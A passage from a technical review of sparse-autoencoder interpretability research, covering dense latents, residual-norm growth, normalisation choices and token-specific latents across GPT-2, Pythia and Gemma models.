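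The difference is larger in a causal test of subject–verb agreement. Delisle and Tan took five latents from the top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They counted how often this switched the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, the preference never switched in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. Post-hoc exclusion raised the rate to 9% in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B, and bypass raised it to 7% and 38%. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with every ranking.

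Pythia-160M's success stayed at zero throughout, but this version of the experiment edited only the last token. In a second version, which edited every token of the SAE's reconstruction, exclusion raised Pythia-160M's success from almost zero to 16%, and bypass raised it to 18%.

Probing showed no such benefit. The probes were simple classifiers that used 20 latents to recognise properties such as a text's sentiment or topic. The average difference in accuracy between standard and bypass SAEs was less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because the method picks latents by how informative they are about the label, and tiles are barely informative. Even when the classifiers used the full activations, removing PC1 changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

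## Are latents that fire on a large share of tokens real features or products of training?

A typical SAE latent should rarely fire. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens. But many dictionaries contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on almost half. Some researchers see these as a flaw in training and penalise them. Others think they represent information that the model needs on most tokens.

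### The densest latents in GPT-2 small

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries differed in size and other training settings, but the same four latents kept appearing:

| Latent | Share of tokens | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | About 40% | More and more towards the end of the context |
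| Early position | About 35% | More towards the beginning, but not on the first token |
| First position | About 30% | Strongly on the first token, weakly on many others |
| Repetition | About 20% | Most strongly on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess moves |

The first-position latent counts as dense only because of weak activations on other tokens. First tokens made up only 1.6% of the data, so about 95% of the latent's activations must have been on later tokens. On first tokens, its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Its other activations were much smaller and followed no obvious pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect that these come from interference, meaning that other activations happen to overlap with the first-position direction. A JumpReLU threshold above these small values would leave the latent firing on about 2% of tokens, too few to count as dense.

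A large TopK budget also produces dense latents. If 512 of 2,048 latents must fire on every token, the average latent fires on 25% of tokens, whatever the model. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so an SAE with a budget that large can reconstruct activations well by using the same high-variance directions for every token. Gao and colleagues saw such solutions from about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. The training settings explain this density, but they are less likely to explain the four recurring latents, which reappeared when the settings changed.

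The Bloom SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, have similar latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes two of them in the layer 8 SAE. Latent 16021 fires on 6% to 38% of tokens at the first 40 positions and almost never later, while latent 4760 fires on 9% to 22% of late tokens. Broad latents for early and late positions in GPT-2 are therefore not unique to TopK SAEs.

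Dorrell came across dense latents while applying this SAE to the wrong layers. On activations from layer 6, latent 16021 fired on every one of the first 40 tokens. On layer 4, latent 4760 fired on at least 99% of tokens after position 40, and on layer 10 another latent's firing rate rose from 1–3% of tokens to 84–99%. A mismatched hook point can therefore create dense latents in an ordinary SAE. A higher FVU is some indication of the mismatch. It was 0.14 at the correct layer and 0.25 to 0.30 one layer away.

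### Removing the dense directions from Gemma 2

If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of its data, removing the information they represent would not help, because new ones would form. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text and found the subspace spanned by the dense latents. They then deleted that part of every activation and trained a new SAE on the rest:

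$$x' = x - P_{\text{dense}}\,x$$

Here $P_{\text{dense}}$ projects an activation onto the subspace of the dense latents. For comparison, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents.

Few dense latents formed when the dense subspace was removed, whereas the control SAE still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps. According to a summary of the revised paper, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 with the same outcome.

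This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. The control matched the number of latents but not the variance removed, so it may have been a much milder intervention. Deleting the subspace would also remove a dense latent that merely combines many unrelated sparse features, and Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may do this. A stricter control would delete an equal amount of variance from directions that sparse latents use.

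An earlier workshop version of this work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained with different seeds learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

Sparsity does little to determine the axes of such a subspace. Suppose the model stores two quantities, $u$ and $v$, that are both non-zero on nearly every token. An SAE can represent them separately or as $u + v$ and $u - v$, and either way it needs about two active latents per token. If $u$ and $v$ were rare and seldom occurred together, the mixed version would need two active latents where the separate one needs only one, so sparsity would favor the separate version. A single dense latent may therefore be a mixture, even if the subspace as a whole is real.

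### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Gao and colleagues often found two latents with nearly opposite decoder directions (cosine similarity close to −1) among the ten densest in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The first-position and repetition latents always seemed to have such an opposite. The less dense latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. The researchers guessed that the pairs were an optimisation failure, in which one latent cancelled spurious activations of the other.

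Sun and colleagues measured how common these pairs are with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, it is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If latent $i$'s encoder and decoder each have a cosine of −0.95 with those of another latent, the score is 0.90. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found that high scores came only from opposites. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and for a TopK SAE on layer 11 of GPT-2 small.

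Opposite encoders are hard to reconcile with cancellation, because two latents can cancel only if both are active. In Gao and colleagues' design, a latent's value before TopK is $e \cdot (x - b)$, where $b$ is a shared bias. A latent with the encoder $-e$ has the negative of that value, so the two can never both be positive. The workshop paper also found that most dense latents never fire together with their opposites. Gao and colleagues reported only the decoder similarity, so their explanation could still be correct for some pairs in GPT-2. Counting how often both latents in a pair fire on the same token would test this.

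A simpler explanation is that these SAEs do not allow negative activations. Suppose that the model stores a quantity $v$ along one direction, and that $v$ is equally often −2, −1, 1 and 2. The SAE can use one latent and set its decoder bias to the lowest value, or it can set the bias to zero and use a separate latent for each sign:

| Value of $v$ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
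| One latent, bias at −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Positive latent, bias at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Negative latent, bias at 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both solutions reconstruct $v$ perfectly, but the pair has a total average activation of 1.5 instead of 2, so an L1 penalty favours it. Each member of the pair fires half the time.

The same reasoning works for any distribution. With a bias of $b$, the two latents have a total average activation of

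$$\mathbb{E}[z_+ + z_-] = \mathbb{E}|v - b|$$

which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $v$. No more than half of the values can be above the median and no more than half below it, so neither latent fires on more than half of the tokens. One latent is enough only if the median is also the minimum, which requires $v$ to have its lowest value at least half the time. Sparse features meet this condition easily, because they are absent from most tokens.

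Dorrell proved that an L1-penalised dictionary never needs more than two latents for one-dimensional data, even if some values form a distant cluster. The proof also shows when a second latent helps. Let $q$ be the share of tokens on which the variable has its minimum value, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty strength. With one latent, the error at the minimum is $\lambda(1-q)/q$, and a second latent lowers the loss only if this error is greater than $\lambda$. For a small penalty, that happens when $q < 1/2$. In a simulation with ten latents available, eight were silent after training.

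The theory fits the firing rates in Gemma 2, where dense latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It may also explain another finding from the workshop paper, that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. A dense variable may have a median well away from zero, which the bias has to supply, whereas a sparse feature is zero on most tokens and requires nothing from the bias.

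However, the proof applies to an L1 penalty, while Sun and colleagues found their pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which limit the number of active latents rather than their total strength. Under that kind of limit, the pair in the four-value example has no advantage, because one of its members is always active, while the single latent is inactive a quarter of the time.

For a bell-shaped variable, though, a limit on the number of active latents also favours pairs. Suppose $v$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a latent is inactive when $v$ is within 0.5 of the bias. With a pair and a bias of 0, both latents are inactive on 38% of tokens and each fires on 31%. With one latent and a bias of −2.5, $v$ is that close to the bias on only about 2% of tokens. The pair therefore avoids many more activations, with a similar maximum error on the tokens where no latent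 fires.

Allowing negative activations removes the reason for the pairs. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the $k$ values largest in absolute size, with their signs, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. Across four language models, this improved reconstruction and made the latents more interpretable. Dorrell, crediting Sun and colleagues, reports that the dense pairs disappear with this activation function. In toy experiments, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also represented an opposed pair with one signed latent, although this became less reliable as more pairs were active at once.

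The dense direction therefore comes from the model, but the SAE splits it into two latents because its activations cannot be negative. As a result, an ordinary SAE can have nearly twice as many dense latents as there are dense directions. Signed activations would combine each pair into one latent, but they would not make the information sparser, since that latent would fire on roughly as many tokens as the two halves together.

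### What dense latents represent in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope. Apart from the position latents, they found five classes, most of which are concentrated in particular layers.

In the early layers, some latents depend on a token's part of speech. The best predictor was whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, which the paper calls a "meaningful word". On about 200,000 tokens labelled by part of speech, this predicted whether many of the latents fired with an AUROC of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no predictor, that means an error rate of about a fifth, averaged equally between tokens where the latent fires and tokens where it does not. Many of these latents fire on only slightly more than 10% of tokens, and the paper attributes the jumps in the number of these latents between layers to variability in SAE training.

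The context-binding latents in the middle layers are more surprising. They fire on long stretches of text, and their meaning seems to change from one text to another. In layer 12, for example, latents 7541 and 2009 form an opposite pair. In one text they distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they distinguished healthcare from press conferences.

To test whether Gemma uses these directions, Sun and colleagues gave it at least 400 tokens of a text and let it continue. They then steered the continuation towards one latent in a pair, at twice the strength that latent had reached in the text. A language model judged which of the two topics each continuation resembled. When steering changed the judgement, it did so in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one in layer 12. If steering had no effect, both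 figures would be about 50%.

For the best pairs, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples of the two topics came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This supports the idea that the direction works like a register that holds whichever topic is currently active. According to the paper, though, the direction could instead represent a general property that is hard to put into words, such as a distinction between background and main events, which would also attach to different topics in different texts.

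Near the output, some latents help to control how confident the model is. The output matrix turns the final activation into a score for each vocabulary item, but some directions in that activation have almost no direct effect on these scores. Sun and colleagues measured what fraction of the length of each latent's encoder vector lies in the space spanned by the ten directions with the least effect. For a random direction in Gemma 2 2B, this would be about 0.07. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had a fraction above 0.2, but three quarters of those were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

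A direction that the output matrix ignores can still change the prediction through the final RMSNorm. Suppose the rest of the activation has length 10. Adding a component of length 10 in the ignored direction multiplies the total length by 1.41, so the normalisation divides every score by 1.41. If the top token led its only rival by 4 points, its lead falls to 2.8 and its probability falls from 98% to 94%. Removing one pair of these latents lowered the entropy of Gemma's predictions, making them more confident. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm scale fixed, as expected from this mechanism. Other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so they must do something else.

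The last layer also has latents for the first letter of the next token. Latent 15287 fires on 16% of tokens and affects the scores of tokens beginning with "r". Sun and colleagues found 114 latents for which at least 90% of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens shared a first character. Only 21 of these were dense, and some that fired less often were specific to longer prefixes such as "br". The 21 made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary.

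Each layer has a pair of dense latents that reconstructs PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity neither removed these latents nor added many more. They align with PC1 much more closely than the unstable latents in Delisle and Tan's TopK dictionaries do. The other dense latents have little of their length along PC1 or even along the first five principal components, so high variance does not explain them.

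These classes and the position latents together account for less than half of Gemma 2 2B's dense latents. The tests used to identify them are also fairly lenient, and some latents pass more than one, so it is too early to say that most dense latents have a known function, though several clearly do.

### Should training penalise dense latents?

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing high frequency latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, thought SAEs would be better without dense latents and added a penalty on them to the training loss. Gemma Scope 2 later used a similar penalty. A practical argument for the penalty is that a latent that fires on a third of all tokens is hard to describe from examples, and most dense latents in Gemma 2 still have no explanation.

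Sun and colleagues object that the penalty removes real information from the dictionary. The model's activations still contain the dense direction, so the SAE must either leave it in the reconstruction error or spread it over sparser latents. If no latent may fire on more than 10% of tokens, representing a quantity that is non-zero on every token takes at least ten latents. Each might look like a separate sparse feature, such as uncertainty in code or at the start of a sentence, when the model has a single axis for uncertainty. The penalty would then replace a dense latent that is hard to interpret with several sparse ones that researchers could easily mistake for distinct features. None of these papers tests whether this happens.

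Chen and Batson (2025), in *Interpretable dense features*, studied a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input, in one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, six of its ten densest latents were interpretable. This is a higher share than in the Gemma taxonomy and gives some reason for optimism about interpreting dense latents directly, though ten latents are a small sample.

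As a compromise, *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a small linear bottleneck beside the SAE. The bottleneck compresses each activation to a few numbers with no sparsity requirement, so it takes over much of the dense information from the SAE. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a bottleneck with 24 dimensions, about 1% of the model's width, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. It also improved the SAEs' results on sparse probing and on a test of whether editing latents affects only the intended property.

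This seems better than a penalty for most purposes, because the reconstruction keeps the dense information without forcing it into sparse latents. It also supports the view that the dense latents share a small subspace, as the ablation in layer 25 suggested. However, the meaning of the 24 numbers is no more obvious than that of the latents they replace, so anyone studying how Gemma regulates its confidence or keeps track of a topic would still have to interpret them.

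### GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia compared

Most of the evidence on individual classes comes from one model:

| Class of dense latent | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the context | Layer 8, early and late | All parts of the model |
| First position | Layer 8 | Not expected, since Gemma Scope's training data left out BOS |
| Position in the sentence or paragraph | Not tested | Mainly before layer 10 |
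| Repetition | Layer 8 | Not a class in the taxonomy |
| Part of speech | Not tested | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Not tested | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | Not tested | Layer 25 |
| First letter of the next token | Not tested | Last layer |
| PC1 | Probably the first-position latent | One pair in each layer |
| Opposite pairs | Layers 8 and 11 | Layers 16 and 25 |

The clearest similarities between the models are dense latents that track position in the context and dense latents that form opposite pairs. Neither depends on learned position embeddings, although these may strengthen the position latents in GPT-2.

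The apparent differences between GPT-2 and Gemma may only reflect where researchers looked. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents by hand in one layer, three quarters of the way through GPT-2. Gemma's next-letter latents are dense only in the last layer, so the equivalent place to look in GPT-2 would be layer 11. Sun and colleagues tested that layer for opposite pairs but did not classify its latents. GPT-2 could also regulate its confidence the same way Gemma does, because LayerNorm divides by the activation's standard deviation. Gemma 2 could also have a repetition latent among its many unexplained latents.

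Nobody seems to have published a count of Pythia's dense latents, a taxonomy of them or an antipodality test. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes experiments on Pythia-1B, but they concern signed latents, not dense ones. If the theory is right, Pythia's SAEs should have opposite pairs, since the theory requires only a dense variable and non-negative activations. Checking this would take little compute, because the antipodality score needs only the weights of a released dictionary, such as EleutherAI's for Pythia-160M, and a short run over ordinary text would show which latents are dense.

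## How do growing residual norms and input normalisation affect the latents and their scores?

An SAE minimises squared error, so the lengths, or norms, of the activation vectors affect what it learns. On most tokens the norm grows from layer to layer, which makes it hard to compare dictionaries from different layers. Within a layer, the few tokens with massive activations have far larger norms than the rest, which distorts that layer's scores.

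### How fast the norm grows

In May 2023, two researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and measured the residual stream's norm at each of its 48 layers. They left out the first token, whose norm rises sharply in the early layers and falls again near the end. On other tokens the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, most steadily between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ over 48 layers. The norm grew faster in GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of the residual stream's coordinates, which is proportional to the norm, rose from about 2 to almost 16 over 12 layers.

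Their preferred explanation for the growth is LayerNorm. Suppose an early layer writes a vector $v$ that would be better removed at a later layer. The later layer could cancel it by writing $-v$, but its input is normalised and so doesn't show the length of $v$. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger norm, which reduces $v$'s share of the normalised stream. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the share of an unchanged vector falls to 41% of its original value after 20 layers and 17% after 40.

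The measurements support only part of this explanation. The researchers found that the attention heads' output weights grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of constant size to the MLPs of layers 30 to 43, the outputs also grew by 4.5% per layer. So the growth seems to come from the weights and not from some property of the text that LayerNorm doesn't remove. But the MLP test is rough, because the random vectors switched on about four times as many neurons as real activations did.

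A commenter objected that these results show how the norm grows but do little to explain why, and one of the researchers agreed that their explanation was a guess. Perhaps later layers have better information and should have more influence. The researchers had also argued that growth must be useful because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages it. They later added that many training programs exempt LayerNorm's scaling parameters from the penalty, in which case weight decay may do little to discourage growth. The norms of some EleutherAI models fall in the later layers, which is another problem for the explanation. A model could also erase old information after all if it can predict the LayerNorm scale.

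*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) adds that size is almost free when a model computes its output but has consequences when it learns. Ignoring the mean and the learned parameters, normalisation divides $x$ by its length, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

Doubling the norm leaves the next block's input unchanged but halves the gradient that flows back through it.

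### Pythia and Gemma

Later measurements found that residual norms grow in all three families, though over different ranges of layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports total growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, with average growth per layer of 11.1% and 7.7%. The Gemma total must cover only part of the model, since growth of 7.7% per layer reaches 1.5 in five or six layers. In GPT-2 small, growth of 11.1% per layer would take 14 layers to reach 4.3, but the model has only 12, so the two figures are probably different kinds of average. The per-layer rates are safer to compare, and by that measure growth appears slower in Gemma.

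For a Pythia model, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that the norm grew by a factor of 3.7 over the five layers it examined. These did not include the final layers, where the 2023 researchers noticed a decline in some EleutherAI models.

Gemma 2 is a test of the explanations because it normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, so neither larger weight matrices nor a hidden property of the input can make the output longer. The growth has to come mostly from the learned gains that follow this second normalisation, or from outputs adding up over many layers. The 2B model also multiplies its embeddings by 48, so the stream may start out large relative to what each layer adds. Nobody seems to have separated these effects.

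### The same penalty means different things at different layers

Suppose that every activation at one layer is $c$ times as long as at another but otherwise identical. An SAE can handle this by making each latent's activation $c$ times as large. Write $E$ for the original squared error, $S$ for the sum of the latents' activations and $N$ for the number of active latents. The losses with an L1 and an L0 penalty become

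$$c^2E + \lambda cS = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c}S\right), \qquad c^2E + \lambda N = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}N\right)$$

Eightfold growth therefore makes a fixed L1 penalty 8 times weaker and a fixed L0 penalty 64 times weaker. Take one latent whose decoder direction has length one, and set $\lambda = 1$:

| | Before growth | After eightfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.8 | 6.4 |
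| Squared error if the latent stays off | 0.64 | 41 |
| Best activation with an L1 penalty | 0.3 (63% too weak) | 5.9 (8% too weak) |
| Best activation with an L0 penalty | 0 | 6.4 |

With the L0 penalty, using the latent is worthwhile only if it removes more than 1 unit of squared error, so it is inactive at the first layer and active at the second, even though the model represents the same thing at both. Training SAEs on raw activations with one coefficient for every layer would therefore tend to give deeper dictionaries more active latents per token, and perhaps more dense latents, as an artifact of training. TopK avoids this problem because multiplying all the values by $c$ does not change which are largest.

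Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each hook point by a fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared norm is one. Raw norms varied by orders of magnitude between hook points, and after this step the same sparsity coefficient worked more reliably across them. After training, they built the factor back into the SAE's weights so that users can feed it raw activations, which also puts the latents' activations back in raw units. A value of 20 may therefore be strong for a latent in layer 5 and weak for one in layer 20.

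The problem is clearest in an SAE trained on every layer at once. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained single TopK dictionaries on all layers of several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Squared error would have favoured the layers with the largest activation norms, so they standardised each activation and trained on the FVU. When they converted the reconstructions back to the original scale, the squared error still rose with depth. Scale also seems to have interfered through a secondary loss meant to revive latents that never fire, which they had left in squared-error form. They attribute erratic numbers of dead latents and worse reconstruction at the last layer to this loss.

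Comparing activation values between models is no safer. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the norms in Pythia and GPT-J were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as in Llama, depending on the layer. Standardising the inputs doesn't fully solve this. Lawson and colleagues used standardised inputs and 32 active latents per token for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same width, but the latents' activations added up to 197 on average in GPT-2 and 76 in Pythia. A rule such as "count a latent as active above 5" would be stricter for Pythia. It would be fairer to set the threshold after dividing each latent's activation by its own maximum on a common text.

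### Four ways to prepare the activations

A single factor per hook point still leaves the longest tokens dominating the squared error. Delisle and Tan tested four treatments that do change the balance, using TopK SAEs with 64 active latents:

- Unit norm subtracts the mean activation, scales each token's vector to length one and stores the original length.
- Coordinate normalisation also subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates, much as OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries do.
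- Whitening rescales the principal components so that their variances are more nearly equal.
- Norm filtering drops every training activation more than ten times as long as the median.

They reversed each transformation before scoring the reconstruction. The table gives the content FVU, which leaves out PC1, with the language model's loss in brackets when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

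| Treatment | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 (4.114) | 0.221 (3.196) | 0.198 (3.042) |
| Unit norm | 0.138 (4.129) | 0.222 (3.193) | Not tested |
| Coordinate normalisation | 0.138 (4.129) | 0.222 (3.201) | 0.195 (3.038) |
| Whitening | 0.134 (4.136) | 0.218 (3.202) | 0.200 (3.041) |
| Norm filtering | 76.9 (5.320) | 1.85 (3.504) | 24.3 (3.769) |
| PC1 bypass, same budget | 0.134 (4.116) | 0.219 (3.184) | 0.195 (3.036) |

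Apart from norm filtering, the treatments barely affect reconstruction. None of the others changes the content FVU by more than 2% or the model's loss by more than about 0.02. This is surprising for GPT-2, where first tokens dominate the ordinary squared error. But the comparison covers only reconstruction. Unit norm might improve the importance ranking, because it removes most of the size difference that lets irreproducible latents reach the top, but Delisle and Tan did not measure this for these SAEs.

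In GPT-2, whitening lowered the content FVU slightly but raised the total FVU by 13%, because PC1 no longer counts for more than other directions during training. The whitening was also incomplete. To avoid inflating tiny directions, the procedure added a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every component's variance before rescaling. PC1 is so dominant in GPT-2 that this added amount is more than twice the average variance of the other components, so a typical direction would end up with about a third of PC1's variance instead of an equal amount. Whitening had a large effect only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it cut the content FVU by 39%.

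### Why dropping the long tokens fails

Norm filtering seems like a natural remedy for Pythia, whose massive activations are not confined to the first token, and it finds the right kind of token. In a related count, tokens above a norm cutoff made up 1.4% of GPT-2's text and 2.9% of Pythia-1.4B's. GPT-2 has about one such token per passage, so Pythia-1.4B has about two, close to the estimate of two or three per text for Pythia-160M.

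When the SAE was applied to these tokens again, GPT-2's total FVU rose to 3.5, far worse than always outputting the mean activation, and its loss rose by 1.2 nats per prediction. This is probably because the encoder is linear up to the TopK step, so an activation 47 times as far from the mean as usual produces very large values in any latents that overlap with it even slightly, and the SAE was never trained to make those latents' decoder directions add up to the right vector.

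On the tokens that remained, the SAE did well, but only slightly better than one trained on everything:

| Content FVU on tokens below the cutoff | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all tokens | 0.1359 | 0.2287 | 0.1978 |
| Trained without long tokens | 0.1338 | 0.2277 | 0.1952 |

The improvement is 1.5% in GPT-2, 0.4% in Pythia and 1.4% in Gemma. Massive tokens therefore take up little of the dictionary's capacity for ordinary text, even though they dominate the variance. They distort the score and the ranking much more than they damage the other latents.

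Filtering can still make sense for an SAE meant only for reading ordinary tokens. Anyone who inserts an SAE trained with filtering into a running model should leave the filtered tokens' activations unchanged. This probably applies to Gemma Scope too, since Lieberum and colleagues excluded the BOS token from both training and evaluation.

### Scores of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also evaluated public dictionaries by dividing content FVU by total FVU. A ratio near 1 means that the ordinary score is a fair guide to the error outside PC1. All the figures below use 128-token contexts, with layer numbers in brackets:

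| Dictionaries | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2, normalised activations | | 1.03 (8) | |
| OpenAI GPT-2, original activations | | 10.9 (8) | |
| Pythia-160M | | 8.1 (6) | |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 1.06 (6) | 1.25 (12) | 1.04 (22) |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 1.04 (9) | 1.56 (21) | 1.05 (35) |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 (7) | 2.2 (13) | 1.4 (22) |
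| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 175–220 (7) | 92–105 (18) | 4.0 (30) |
| Qwen Scope, without extreme tokens | 1.03 (7) | 1.03 (18) | 1.09 (30) |

The two GPT-2 rows describe the same dictionary. Because OpenAI scales every token to the same length, the published score is a fair guide to content. Converting the reconstructions back to GPT-2's original units before computing the FVU brings the distortion back. A score for these SAEs therefore means little unless we know the space in which the error was measured.

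At a given layer, the ratio depends on the activations and hardly at all on the SAE. The four Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model differ in width and sparsity, and their content FVU ranges from 0.22 to 0.30, but the ratio is 1.246 for all of them. The formula $1/(1 - w_1)$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share, predicts this when an SAE reconstructs PC1 well. Measuring $w_1$ once at a hook point is therefore enough to correct the scores of every such SAE there, provided that the text, context length and choice of tokens stay the same.

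For Pythia, the ratio falls to 1.49 in 2,049-token contexts. Delisle and Tan use this as their headline figure for the set. It makes Pythia look better than Gemma Scope 2, but Pythia looks much worse at the context length they used for the other sets.

Gemma Scope 2's ratio of about 2 is harder to explain. It implies that PC1 holds roughly half the variance in the early and middle layers of Gemma 3 1B, even without special tokens. Leaving out BOS works fairly well for Gemma 2 but is evidently not enough for Gemma 3 1B. Delisle and Tan do not identify the tokens responsible.

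Qwen Scope, a 2026 set of SAEs for the Qwen models, shows how misleading the total FVU can be. Its developers removed activations with extreme norms from the training data but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and at the early and middle layers all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens. For one layer 18 SAE, putting those tokens back improved the total FVU from 0.33 to 0.23 but raised the content FVU from 0.34 to 20.8. The SAE reconstructs the extreme tokens very poorly, but they have so much variance that the total FVU improves anyway. At layer 30 the cutoff matters, because 20 times the median removes nothing and leaves the ratio at about 4.

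### PC1's dominance depends on the layer

In several of these sets the ratio is highest in the middle of the model, which is also where researchers most often train SAEs. Pythia-1.4B shows how much can change by the end. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs at three of its 24 layers and measured what percentage of the 50 most important latents recurred with another seed:

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top 50, standard SAE | Top 50, PC1 bypass |
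|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14 | 68 |
| 12 | 93.0% | 8 | 92 |
| 23 | 11.1% | 96 | 92 |

At the last layer, the most important latents are highly reproducible without any correction. All three rows use the same model, text, SAE design and training budget, so the failure at layer 12 cannot be a general property of Pythia or of TopK. This comparison between layers is stronger evidence for the role of PC1 than the comparison between model families, although the last layer also differs in other ways, such as being close to the output.

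In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance falls from 92% after block 6 to 87% after block 8, 78% after block 9 and 45% after block 10. Some of this decline may come from ordinary tokens growing. If the massive tokens stay the same size while the spread of the others grows by a factor $g$, the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest falls by $g^2$. Between blocks 6 and 9 that ratio drops from 12.2 to 3.6, which requires the spread to grow by 23% per block. The drop after block 10 would require the spread to double in one block, so the model is probably also cancelling the massive activations there, as Llama and Qwen models do near the end.

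The share rises again to 64% after the last block. PC1 is fitted separately at each layer, so here it may be a different direction, unrelated to massive activations. After the final LayerNorm, the share falls to 6%.

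## How do the tokenizer, the vocabulary size and the choice of layer produce single-token latents?

An SAE can always lower its error by identifying the current token, because the same tokens recur. This produces single-token latents, which fire on one vocabulary item and its close variants, such as "comment" and "comments". GPT-2 small appears to have many more of these latents than Gemma 2, especially at layer 0, but the published counts for the two models are based on different hook points, dictionary sizes and detection rules.

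### Why common tokens are cheap to reconstruct

At any hook point, the average activation of a token $w$ differs from the overall average $\bar{x}$ by some vector $m_w$. Each activation of that token then has the form

$$x = \bar{x} + m_w + c$$

where $c$ depends on the context and averages to zero. If an SAE has a latent that fires whenever $w$ occurs and writes $m_w$, its mean squared error falls by $p_w\|m_w\|^2$, where $p_w$ is the token's share of the text.

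If a word makes up one token in 1,000 and its $m_w$ has a length of 10, its latent lowers the error by 0.1. A latent for a topic that is just as common but moves the activation by only 3 lowers the error by 0.009. If a word's $m_w$ also has a length of 10 but the word makes up only one token in a million, its latent lowers the error by 0.0001. A dictionary of limited size therefore reconstructs text best if common words have their own latents and rare words share them.

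*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) argues that both factors favour common tokens in practice. In OpenWebText, which Bloom trained on, some short token sequences are more than a million times as common as others. A token's activation in a long text also tends to resemble its activation in isolation. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations in context with the isolated activations of different tokens, the closest match was the current token more than 20% of the time in every model and layer they tested. This included Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

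As expected, tokens that are more common in OpenWebText have smaller reconstruction errors and activate fewer latents in Bloom's SAEs at layers 5, 8 and 11.

### Token latents in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries

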